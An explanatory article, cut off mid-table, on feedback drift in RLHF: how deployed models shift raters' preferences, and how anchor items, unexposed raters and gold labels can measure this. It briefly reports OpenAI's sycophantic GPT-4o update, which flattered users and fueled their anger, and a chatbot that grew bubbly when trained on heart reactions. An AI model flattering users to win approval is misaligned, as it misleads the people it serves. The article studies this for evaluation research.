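# Unexposed evaluators and fixed reference sets as guards against feedback drift

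## How a model comes to shape the ratings used to train it

Companies that build AI models train them partly on people's opinions of the models' answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, they show several of its answers to a rater, meaning a person who scores, labels or compares model outputs, and record which answer the rater prefers. They use many such choices to train a separate model, the reward model, to predict what raters will like. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings.

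Human opinion is only one part of training. Where a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that has to pass tests, developers can reward correctness directly. Opinion matters for qualities that are hard to check this way, such as tone, tact, how much to explain, and whether advice was useful. Lambert points out that the preferred answer doesn't have to be right, only better than the alternatives shown. AI judges now supply some of these judgments too, and Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data for the latest models as unknown.

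### Deployment, rating, retraining

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep revising both the preference data and the reward models, though diagrams usually show one pass through the three steps. Each family of models has its own characteristic phrasing, and a model improves more from ratings of its own recent answers than from ratings of another model's, so raters keep getting fresh output from the current model. In the typical vendor contract that Lambert describes, batches of ratings arrive weekly for about six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A rater can easily spend weeks reading output from the model that the ratings are shaping.

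With ordinary users the loop can run much faster. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, releases a version of its coding model Composer to users, turns their reactions into a reward signal, retrains the model, then tests and deploys the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can go out as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

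In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from Meta's chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. They then trained language models to score well on a weighted mix of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the most weight on hearts drew 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them. Its tone also became more positive and bubbly. When the team pushed this training too far, the model began closing conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

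In both cases people react to a model, the developer changes the model to suit their reactions, and many of the same people keep using it. If using it changes what they like, their next reactions will pass that change on to the next version. Neither team measured whether this happened. Their reports show only that the process that could cause it exists and operates at scale. Lambert lists among the field's open questions whether repetitive labeling shifts a person's preferences.

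Feedback drift is any change in the ratings people would give to the same output, whatever the cause. The part that the deployed model causes is called performative drift. The term comes from *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), which distinguishes it from "intrinsic drift", or change from any other source, and notes that a system can have both at once.

### What can move a score between two versions

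Suppose version 1 of an assistant averages a rating of 3.9 out of 5 in spring, and version 2 averages 4.2 in autumn. Version 2 may be better, but several other factors can also change the average.

Raters' standards may have shifted for all models, for instance because AI has improved and last year's good answer now looks ordinary. This is shared drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports it in blind votes on models that had not changed. Rising standards lower scores, so they would hide part of a real improvement in version 2.

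The autumn raters may also have spent the summer working with version 1. If they have come to prefer the kind of answers it gives, and version 2 gives the same kind, they will score version 2 higher than they would have in spring. This lasting change is an exposure effect, and it is present even when the rater sees no suggestion from the model. A suggestion effect is more immediate. Many rating tools display a model's proposed score or draft critique next to the item, and the rater's judgment shifts toward it.

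Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found both effects in one experiment. Participants looked briefly at arrays of twelve faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. After 150 trials alone, they did 300 more with an AI that leaned toward "sad", each time answering first, then seeing the AI's answer, then having the chance to switch. The suggestion effect appeared when the AI disagreed with them: they switched 32.7% of the time, compared with about 4% for people who got a second chance with no partner. Their first answers also shifted, although they gave these before seeing the AI's answer for that array. They called 49.9% of arrays sad when working alone and 56.3% when working with the AI, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. Hiding the AI's answer would not remove this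 shift, because the participants' judgement had already changed. However, the task was perceptual and the researchers measured the change while participants were still working with the AI, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how much, or for how long, a chatbot changes its raters' judgement.

Finally, a new version of the model may draw different raters. This matters most where few users rate. Han and colleagues report that only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and that hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A version that attracted more people looking for company would collect more hearts even if no one's opinions had changed.

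Developers usually address these worries with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the two groups over the same days. This controls for shared drift and turnover, which affect both groups equally. It controls less well for exposure, because users in both groups have already used earlier versions. If those versions taught them to like a certain style, a new version with more of that style will win the test. The result accurately measures what these users now prefer, but it doesn't show whether they would have preferred the same thing had they never used the model.

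### Performative prediction

A branch of machine learning theory studies this situation. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road is no longer the fastest.

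In the theory, the data people produce depends on which model is in use. Retraining fits the next model to the data people produced under the current one. A performatively stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already fits the data people produce when it is in use.

Stability means only that a model fits the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on a feature of the coin, with strength μ, and partly on the model's own prediction, with strength ε. If predictions had no effect on the coin, the model would settle on μ. The stable model settles on μ/(1 − ε) instead. The model with the lowest error on the data it produces, which the theory calls performatively optimal, settles on μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, the three values are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.33. The optimal model overshoots because a more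 lopsided coin is easier to predict. So neither retraining until the model stops changing nor minimizing its error recovers the answer that would have held without the model's influence.

### Hardt's model, and a ranking that flips

How strong can the influence be before retraining goes astray? Earlier results mostly required it to be weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops that requirement and works out where the loop ends up. Hardt's own illustration is a video site that predicts watch time and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, but the algebra carries over to ratings. Let x be an item, such as a particular kind of answer. When a model that gives x the score h(x) is in use, the expected rating of x is

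a(x) + β(x)h(x).

Here a(x) is the part of the rating that does not depend on the model, and β(x) is the strength of the model's influence on the rating of item x. If β(x) is 0.3, raising the model's score by one point raises people's ratings by 0.3. This linear response is an assumption, and nobody has shown that it holds for people who rate chatbots, but it makes the loop simple enough to follow by hand.

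Take a developer who retrains by minimizing squared error and has plenty of ratings. The best new score for an item is then its expected rating, so if the model in round t gives x the score hₜ(x), the next one gives

hₜ₊₁(x) = a(x) + β(x)hₜ(x).

At a stable point the new score equals the old one. Call it h\*(x). Then h\*(x) = a(x) + β(x)h\*(x), and moving the terms in h\* to one side gives

h\*(x) = a(x) / (1 − β(x)).

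For β(x) between 0 and 1, each round of retraining multiplies the score's distance from its stable value h\*(x) by β(x). The score converges to h\*(x) from any starting point, more slowly the stronger the model's influence. If a(x) is positive, h\*(x) is greater than a(x), and a fraction β(x) of h\*(x) comes from the model's own influence.

In an example with two items rated from 0 to 1, people who have never been exposed to the model rate item A at 0.5 and item B at 0.4. The model influences ratings of A weakly (β = 0.2) and ratings of B more strongly (β = 0.5). The first model learns from ratings people gave before any deployment.

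| Model | Score of item A | Score of item B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Second | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Third | 0.620 | 0.700 |
| Fourth | 0.624 | 0.750 |
| Stable point | 0.625 | 0.800 |

The two items are tied after one retraining, and from then on the worse one, item B, ranks first. The developer's own data would not reveal the mistake, because the predictions match the ratings exactly at the stable point. The model predicts a rating of 0.8 for item B, and raters give it 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The reversal does not require extreme numbers. With everything else as above, item B overtakes item A as soon as the influence on B exceeds 0.36.

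Hardt draws a more optimistic conclusion, that the feedback loop distorts absolute numbers but preserves the ranking of the alternatives. Hardt argues that if clicks depend 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality (β = 0.9), repeated retraining will still settle on quality. This is correct when the influence is the same for every item, since 0.1 times quality, divided by 1 − 0.9, is quality again. It is slow, however, taking 22 rounds to close 90% of the distance to the stable point. When the influence varies by item, written β(x), Hardt acknowledges that the stable point need not point in the same direction as the stable signal, so the closing claim about rankings is broader than the mathematics supports. Equal influence also seems less plausible for ratings of AI, because raters probably pick up a taste for a bubbly tone more easily than a taste for wrong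 arithmetic.

One of Hardt's remedies is regularization, a standard statistical technique that here penalizes large scores. A penalty of size δ changes the resting place to a(x)/(1 + δ − β(x)). In the example above, any δ greater than 0.7 puts item A back in front. But to choose δ this way, a developer would already have to know both values of β.

A deeper assumption is that a fixed a(x) exists at all. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop it in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their model, users pick the outputs closest to their current taste, the developer retrains on the picks, and the users' whole taste then moves some way toward the new model's average output. When the developer trains only on these picks, the loop has as many resting points as there are items. An item with a large enough head start takes over the model's entire output, and the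 users' taste settles on it too. The starting point can therefore determine where this loop ends up, unless the developer mixes in enough outside data, whereas the outcome of Hardt's loop doesn't depend on where it starts. Real raters presumably fall somewhere between the two, since they bring their own convictions but some of these change as they use the model. How much they change has to be measured.

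### What people would say without the model

The quantity a(x) is what people would say if the model had no influence on them. A developer who knew a(x) exactly would not know from it which answer is better, because people can like bad answers even without the model's influence.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whose training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their response more weight. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it three days after the release. Some of the test users' approval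 may itself have been a result of drift, since they already used ChatGPT, although people liked flattery long before chatbots existed.

Signals from behavior can also fail to measure exactly what the developer wants, even when no rater has drifted. Jackson and colleagues report that their training at one point made Composer ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the reward did not penalize code that the model never wrote. The team noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

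Feedback can therefore go wrong because the model moves ratings away from a(x), or because a(x) already differs from quality. A method that fixes one problem may not fix the other.

### Reading the influence off the retraining record

If β(x) were known, a developer could undo the model's influence with a line of algebra. Hardt proves that, under the right conditions, the loop itself provides the number. Write the update for two successive rounds and subtract one from the other. The term a(x) cancels, which leaves

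hₜ₊₂(x) − hₜ₊₁(x) = β(x)[hₜ₊₁(x) − hₜ(x)].

Each change in an item's score, divided by the change before it, therefore equals β(x). Item B in the table went from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7, so β = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 and a = 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, as expected. For item A (0.5, 0.6, 0.62), β = 0.2. Two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate β. Measuring after the loop has settled does not work, because the scores no longer change and the ratio is zero over zero.

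Even when its other assumptions hold, the method needs many ratings. Hardt's proof assumes an unlimited number. Item A's second change is only 0.02, while an average of a thousand yes-or-no ratings has a sampling error of about 0.015, so measuring the change reliably would take more ratings.

They would not solve the other problem, which is that the cancellation works only if a(x) and β(x) stay the same from one round to the next. Suppose raters become slightly stricter about everything between the second and third models, and a(x) for item B falls from 0.4 to 0.35. The third score is then 0.65 instead of 0.7, so the successive changes are 0.2 and 0.05, and their ratio is 0.25. The developer would conclude that the model has half its actual influence, and that people who had never been exposed to the model would rate item B at 0.5, the same as item A. If raters instead become more lenient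 by the same amount, the ratio is 0.75, and the formula for the stable point gives 1.2, which is above the scale's maximum of 1. A change in the influence itself causes similar errors. If users come to rely on the model more, so that β(x) rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while a(x) stays the same, the ratio is 0.8.

Hardt states that once the signal or the influence varies over time, ratios of successive changes no longer isolate β(x) without further assumptions about how the two evolve. Each new round adds one score per item but can also add two unknowns, a new a(x) and a new β(x), so a longer record does not solve the problem.

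The original theory, by Perdomo and colleagues, rules out shared drift by assuming that the same model, deployed at two different times, produces the same data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, relax this assumption and treat each round's data as a mixture of a response to the model and a component that changes for outside reasons. The stable point then moves over time. They prove that retraining can follow it closely as long as it moves slowly, which is reassuring for a developer who only wants predictions that fit. But retraining follows the total movement whatever its causes, so it does not help separate the two components. New and better AI systems appear every few months, so it is not safe to assume that the standards behind ratings of AI stay constant.

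### Data by design

In any one round, each item has only one model score, so the developer sees the sum a(x) + β(x)h(x) and cannot separate its two terms. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), which studies when ordinary data can reveal the causal effect of predictions, finds that developers need to record what the deployed model predicted as well as what happened afterward. These records help only if they include ratings of the same item, made at the same time, by people whom the model has influenced to different degrees. Ordinary operation seldom produces this variation, so someone has to arrange it.

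Five practical arrangements each supply different missing information. Developers can show raters the same anchor items, unchanged outputs from an earlier round, in every round, so that any change in their scores reveals a change in the raters. They can have unexposed raters, people who have not worked with the model under evaluation, score the same outputs as people who have. They can randomly assign which raters see the model's suggestions and measure the suggestion effect as the difference between the two groups' ratings. They can keep a holdout group of randomly chosen cases or people away from the model's influence and retrain only on feedback from that group. Finally, they can check both raters and models against gold labels, which are verdicts fixed in advance by careful experts or verifiable outcomes, and this is the only one of the five methods that aims to measure quality directly.

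## Re-rating fixed answers to measure how raters drift

The most direct way to find out whether raters have changed is to have them rate the same answers again. In the earlier example, version 1 of an assistant averaged 3.9 out of 5 in spring and version 2 averaged 4.2 in autumn. Suppose the developer saved a few hundred of version 1's spring answers, picked at random, and in autumn mixes these anchor items, unlabeled, with version 2's answers. If the anchor items' average has fallen from 3.9 to 3.7, the raters have become stricter by 0.2, and version 2 is better by 0.5 rather than 0.3. If it has risen to 4.1, two thirds of the apparent improvement came from more lenient rating.

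A developer can also keep an old model in the rating pool and let it answer new prompts. This is easy on a live platform, but if people start asking harder questions, the old model's score will fall even if raters' standards haven't changed. Re-rating saved answers avoids this problem because the questions stay fixed too.

### Difference-in-differences

Statisticians call this calculation a difference-in-differences. Let O be the old version's average rating in the first round, N the new version's average in the second, and A₁ and A₂ the anchors' averages in the two rounds. The corrected gain is

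(N − O) − (A₂ − A₁).

The first bracket mixes the real gain with any change in the raters. Call the real gain G, meaning the difference raters would have seen if they had kept their first-round standards. Let dₙ be the amount by which their standards have since shifted in favor of the new version's answers, so that N − O = G + dₙ. The anchors' scores can move only because the raters moved, so A₂ − A₁ is just dₐ, the shift in favor of the anchors. Sampling error aside, the corrected gain is therefore

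G + dₙ − dₐ.

It equals G only if raters have drifted by the same amount on the new answers as on the old ones. No one can check this directly, because the new answers did not exist in the first round. But a developer can check whether raters have drifted equally across the anchors, by treating one group of anchors as the new version and correcting it with the rest. If the drift is equal, the result should be close to zero.

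If the anchors are a random sample of version 1's spring answers, A₁ and O differ only by chance, and the formula reduces to N − A₂, which compares version 2 with version 1 using autumn ratings for both. Much like an A/B test, this compares the versions under the raters' current standards, and it can't reveal whether the raters have come to prefer one version's style. The developer still needs the spring ratings of the anchors to tell how far the raters have drifted.

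### Old exams and new scorers

Examiners faced rater drift long before AI developers did. When a testing organization reuses an essay question, the new scorers may be stricter or more lenient than those who marked it the first time. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes the usual check, trend scoring, in which current scorers re-mark a selection of the old responses.

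TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for fourth and eighth graders, has scorers re-rate old answers in every participating country. According to *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024), scorers receive 200 responses per question from the previous cycle as part of their normal work, and everyone who scores those questions has to take part. For fourth-grade mathematics in 2019, TIMSS reported that old and new scores matched exactly for 97% of responses on average. This agreement rate doesn't fully measure drift, because the average score would still shift if the other 3% all moved in the same direction.

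Scores can drift even on questions with clear scoring rules. Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, studied a licensing exam for new educators with 80 multiple-choice questions and seven written ones, worth a maximum of about 114 points. The exam had two forms, each given twice. For each form, the testing program drew roughly 500 exams at random from the first sitting, mixed their written answers with those from the second, and had two current scorers mark every one. The current scorers gave the old exams 0.84 points less than the original scorers had on Form A, and 0.72 points more on Form B. Because the drift went in opposite directions within a single testing program, a developer can't measure it once and reuse the number.

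On Form B, candidates averaged 81.2 points at the first sitting and 82.9 at the second, an apparent gain of 1.7. Subtracting the scorers' extra 0.72 points leaves a gain of about 1.0.

The drift also depended on how good the candidate's work was. On Form B, the new scorers' leniency mostly benefited weaker candidates and exceeded 1.5 points at the bottom of the range. On Form A, the extra strictness mostly affected average work. A single correction would have been too large for some candidates and too small for others. The same problem arises when version 2 of a model is much better than version 1, because anchors from version 1 measure drift on mediocre answers and the developer needs to measure it on good ones. Including anchors of widely varying quality helps, because the developer can use those about as good as the new answers, but no such anchors exist for a model that is better than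 anything before it.

Re-rating costs money, and Liao and colleagues tested whether one current scorer per old answer would do instead of two. Using one scorer made almost no difference on average, but it slightly distorted the results for the strongest and weakest candidates, apparently because a third scorer had settled large disagreements on the new exams but not on the singly scored old ones. Old answers used as anchors should therefore go through the same scoring process as new ones.

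How the developer picks the anchors matters too. Old answers chosen for their high scores will tend to score lower when re-rated, because some of them scored well only because the rater was in a generous mood. Donoghue and Sgammato give a constructed example in which the same scoring behavior looks stricter, more lenient or unchanged depending only on how many old answers of each original score are in the sample. Choosing anchors at random avoids the problem. If a developer wants equal numbers of good and bad answers, Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a comparison within each original score. For answers that first received a 3, for example, the developer would compare the new scores with the second scores that other raters gave such answers in the original round.

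### Unchanged models on Chatbot Arena

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to AI on a much larger scale. Their data come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad." The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Many of the models were frozen, meaning they were either dated versions that the vendor offered as unchanging or open models with fixed weights. From May 2023 to August 2024, visitors cast 1,260,967 votes on pairs in which both models were frozen.

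For each vote, the analysis models the chance of "both are bad" as

αₚ + β × (months since May 2023).

Each pair p has its own constant αₚ, which accounts for how good its two models are, so β measures how verdicts on the same two models change over time. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1%. The increase also appears without a regression. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024, and "both are bad" became more common for all fourteen, rising from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

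This would have been invisible without frozen models. Based on the votes, a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" accounted for 19.4% of votes across the whole site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, which on its own would suggest that models had not improved in those fifteen months.

Changes in the prompts, rather than in the voters, might explain some of the trend. The data contain no prompt text, but adjusting for the language, length and difficulty tags they do include lowered the trend only to about 1.6. On easy English prompts with a single exchange, it was 1.30. Vendors might also have changed how they ran a supposedly frozen model. Such changes are less likely for pairs of models whose answers stayed the same length, and for those pairs the trend was 1.16. Part of the rise may therefore have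 other causes, but the trend was positive in all 28 variants of the analysis.

The voters themselves did become harsher. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter only with their own earlier votes, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month, and when the same voter judged the same pair again, it rose by 2.30. They identified voters by network address, so a "voter" may sometimes be a household or an office. As one would expect from shared drift, newcomers also became harsher, with the share on people's first recorded vote rising by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. Newcomers have no recorded practice on the site, so their higher standard presumably came from elsewhere, and other AI products are the obvious candidate.

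The team also tested whether anchors can remove the drift, using the eighteen frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes spread over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how harsh voters were in each month from only the pairs that did not include it, then subtracted this estimate from the model's own results. Before the correction, "both are bad" votes on these models' pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was statistically significant for seventeen of the eighteen. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. This is the check described above, in which some anchors stand in for the new model, and it showed that most of the drift was common to all of them.

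Some of the trend remained after the correction. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend, and the remaining 0.19 points a month adds up to more than two points a year. The choice of anchors also matters. The trend was 2.12 for pairs of open-weight models and 1.41 for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions. Part of that gap may come from the different months in which visitors judged them, but a company that used only open-weight models to correct ratings of its own model might subtract too much. The drift was also uneven. In the week of August 7, 2024, when traffic surged, the share on frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points. Anchors have to be in the pool at the same time as the new model, because a reading from a month earlier would have missed that jump.

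Nobody recorded which AI systems the voters used elsewhere, so the data can't distinguish a voter who had spent a year with ChatGPT from one who had never tried it. This is the larger gap for separating shared drift from performative drift. Voters also wrote a new prompt each time, so the answers varied even though the models were fixed. Chen and colleagues suggest saved pairs of answers as a stricter anchor. The votes end in August 2024. Today's models are far stronger, and it is unclear whether standards have kept rising at the same rate.

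Chen and colleagues also caution against always removing drift. If people now need more from an AI than they did in 2023, the maker of an old model can learn something true from its lower rating. They recommend reporting the corrected and uncorrected figures together.

### One repeated idea at Duke

A much smaller study reaches a more striking conclusion on weaker evidence. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, a researcher scored seven ideas from 0 to 10. An AI system had written six of them, and the seventh, the control, came from a published paper in the researcher's area. The control was the same in both rounds, and the researchers did not know it would come back. Between rounds, the team tuned the system's automatic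 evaluator to match the first-round ratings, then used it to pick each researcher's next six ideas from the same pool of 100.

The AI ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first. But the control idea's score rose by 0.44, and subtracting each person's change on the control left a corrected change of −0.156. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from tuning disappeared once they accounted for drift.

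The 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from −0.766 to 0.454, which includes a substantial loss, no change, and a gain larger than the original 0.29. The study therefore didn't show that tuning helped, but it didn't rule that out either. The drift estimate is just as uncertain. The interval for the control's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise was not statistically significant, and removing one outlying participant reduced it from 0.44 to 0.31.

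Two other results in the same paper suggest that the drift may have been smaller. In a separate group of 24 researchers, all seven ideas were the same in both rounds, and ratings rose by only 0.13 (interval −0.24 to 0.51). The main study also had accidental anchors, because both sets of AI ideas came from the same pool and an average of 2.78 of the six appeared in both rounds. Zhang and colleagues report that ratings for the ideas that appeared in only one round improved by 0.57 before correction. For all six to average 0.29, ratings of the repeated ideas must have barely changed. This estimate is rough because the overlap varied from person to person. But if the repeated AI ideas are the right anchors, almost all of the 0.57 was a real gain, whereas correcting it with the human-written control leaves 0.12.

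Chance may explain why raters became more generous toward the human-written control ideas but not toward the AI ideas. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that reading AI ideas may have changed the baseline against which people judged the control ideas, which scored well above the AI ideas in both rounds. If a run of weaker AI ideas made a good human idea look better, the control scores picked up a shift that did not apply to the AI ideas (dₐ was larger than dₙ in the notation above), and subtracting that shift would have hidden a genuine improvement. An anchor should therefore resemble the outputs it is used to correct.

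### Test-retest noise and the number of anchors

People rate the same thing differently on different days even when their standards haven't changed. Test-retest reliability measures how closely a second rating reproduces the first, with 1 meaning perfectly. It was 0.59 for the control idea at Duke, and the typical random error in a single rating was 1.585 points. A change is the difference between two ratings, each with its own error, so the typical error in one person's change is √2 × 1.585, or about 2.24 points. One researcher's rating of the control would have to move by 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before anyone could be confident that the researcher's view had changed.

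Averaging brings this down. Suppose n people each re-rate k anchors and also rate m new outputs per round. If all the errors are independent and about the same size, the standard error of the corrected gain is

2.24 × √[(1/k + 1/m) / n].

With Duke's numbers (n = 63, k = 1, m = 6) this gives 0.305, for a 95% margin of about ±0.61, which matches the published interval. It also locates the problem. The term for the single control is 1 and the term for the six AI ideas is 1/6, so six sevenths of the variance came from the control. The same 63 people with more anchors would have done better:

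| Anchors per person | Margin on the corrected gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.61 |
| 3 | ±0.40 |
| 6 | ±0.33 |
| 12 | ±0.28 |

Using more than six anchors helps little, because at six the new ideas already contribute as much noise as the anchors do. Only more raters or more new ideas would help. With six anchors and six new ideas, a study would need about 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 0.29. The Duke team used only one control because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes, but the accidental overlap shows that repeating ideas doesn't have to make a survey longer.

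A rater who recognizes an anchor may repeat the earlier score, which makes the drift look smaller than it is. Leaving more time between rounds helps. Giving each anchor to different people from the same pool also helps, but this adds the differences between those people to the noise.

Some items make bad anchors no matter how many are used. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where the same person had rated an identical chatbot reply more than once. One person rated a stock greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this to mean that the person had no opinion about the greeting and gave a number because the form required one. Anchors work better when raters have opinions about them, but even then, steady scores aren't necessarily right. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful"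 to mean "informative" can be consistent while rating something other than what the developer had in mind. Finding an error that was there from the start takes gold labels, because anchors only detect changes in raters.

### A taste that old answers don't reveal

The more serious weakness has nothing to do with noise. Working with a model may teach people to like its particular style, and then they will drift more on answers that have a lot of that style than on answers that have little. Suppose the shift in favor of an answer is

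s + γz,

where s is the change in standards for all answers, z is how much of the style the answer has, and γ is how much raters have come to like it. Putting this into the earlier formula, with zₙ and zₐ as the averages for the new answers and the anchors, gives a corrected gain of

G + γ(zₙ − zₐ).

The shared drift s cancels out, as it should, but the learned taste cancels out only if the new answers and the anchors have the style to the same degree.

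For example, 20% of version 1's answers might end with a few words of encouragement. If its users come to like this over the summer, it might add half a point to a rating by autumn, while their standards otherwise stay the same. The average rating of the anchors, which are version 1's saved answers, then rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points, from 3.9 to 4.0. In version 2, 80% of answers end with encouragement. It scores 4.2, so its corrected gain is 0.2. But 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points of its score come from the new taste, and in spring the same raters would have given it 3.8, below version 1's 3.9. Because the anchors' average rose by only 0.1, the developer would probably conclude that the raters were nearly stable and the new version was better.

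If the anchors had come from an older model that never used such endings, their ratings would not have moved. If version 2 had kept the endings at 20%, the correction would have worked perfectly despite the raters' learned taste. The danger is greatest when training amplifies a style that raters are growing fond of. Training on ratings can do this, just as training on heart reactions made a chatbot bubblier.

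A developer can partly correct for this by choosing anchors with and without the suspected style and comparing how much each group's ratings have moved. In the example, answers with an encouraging ending would have gained half a point and the others nothing. This difference is γ, and subtracting a further 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 from the corrected gain gives the right answer, a loss of 0.1. But the method works only for styles that someone thought to look for, and it can't work for a style that first appeared in version 2, because no older answer has it.

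### Judging answers side by side

The side-by-side choices used to train reward models are less affected by shared drift. Chen and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which a voter has a threshold that an answer must reach to be acceptable. If neither answer reaches it, the voter clicks "both are bad", and otherwise picks the better one. Raising the threshold produces more rejections but doesn't change which answer is better.

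The evidence that relative judgments are stable comes mainly from the 2024 Arena votes. Among votes that picked a winner that year, the stronger model's share had a trend of 0.00 points a month, and the 95% interval for its change over the whole period was −1.9 to +1.9 points. Over the same period, "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and later settled about 4 to 6 points below where it began.

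A learned taste is another matter. A standard way to model such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as

1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)),

where u is how good the voter finds each answer. A change in standards that lowers both u's by the same amount cancels in the subtraction. A liking for one style raises u only for the answer that has it. If two answers are otherwise equally good and the style is worth 0.4 on this scale, the answer with the style wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to favor the style, and nothing in the data would mark it as a recent acquisition.

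The flat trend on Arena doesn't rule this out. It is an average over many pairs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it could hide offsetting changes in individual pairs. If voters had come to like a style that was equally common in weaker and stronger models, the average might not have moved.

Saved pairs of answers offer a better test. The developer keeps two old answers to the same prompt, one with the model's style and one without, and in every round asks raters which is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable. If both answers become less acceptable but the same one keeps winning by the same margin, the raters' standards have risen generally. If the answer with the model's style starts to win more often, a general rise in standards can't fully explain the result, because the raters' relative preferences have changed. The style may also have become more popular among people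 who don't use the model, so the developer needs ratings of the same pairs from people who have never worked with it to find out whether exposure to the model caused the change.

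## Held-out gold labels and frozen automated judges

Anchor items can reveal that raters have changed, but not whether they now judge better or worse. To find that out, a developer has to give each saved answer a gold label, which is a fixed verdict from experts or a checkable outcome. If raters accept more of the saved answers in autumn than they did in spring, the gold labels show whether the additional answers should have been accepted.

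Gold labels can also catch a change that leaves the anchors' average unchanged. Raters who grow careless may accept more bad answers and reject more good ones, and these mistakes can cancel out in the average.

### Making the labels and hiding them

The best time to make a gold set is before the model's release, when few people have worked with it. Several experts should label each answer separately, because one expert is often wrong. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation, and two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and experts err independently, then two experts who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 71% then means that p is about 0.82, and a majority of three such experts would be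 right about 92% of the time.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the experts' errors are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that raters working under the same conditions can shift in the same direction, in which case they still agree with each other and adding more raters doesn't remove the error. Their paper is about stress and offers a hypothesis without data, but the same reasoning applies to three experts who all use the same chatbot.

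When labelers disagree, they can discuss the answer and write down their reasons, or a senior expert can decide. Dropping the disputed answers takes less work, but it makes the gold set easier than the real work. Raters' standards also have the most room to shift on borderline answers, so it is better to keep these answers and report them separately.

The developer then mixes the gold items, unmarked, into the raters' ordinary work. If one task in twenty is a gold item, a rater who completes 400 tasks a week judges 20 gold items. For someone who is right 85% of the time, the 95% margin on 20 items is about ±16 points, which is far too wide to judge anyone on a single week. Fifty such raters produce 1,000 gold judgments a week, which narrows the margin to about ±2 points, enough to notice a change in the group. Raters shouldn't learn which tasks were gold or what the right verdicts were, because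 that feedback, though good training, changes the judgment the developer is trying to measure.

### More lenient or less accurate?

Suppose a gold set has 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. The table shows the raters' results in spring and two possible results for autumn.

| | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | Agreement with gold | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 15 | 15 | 85% | 50% |
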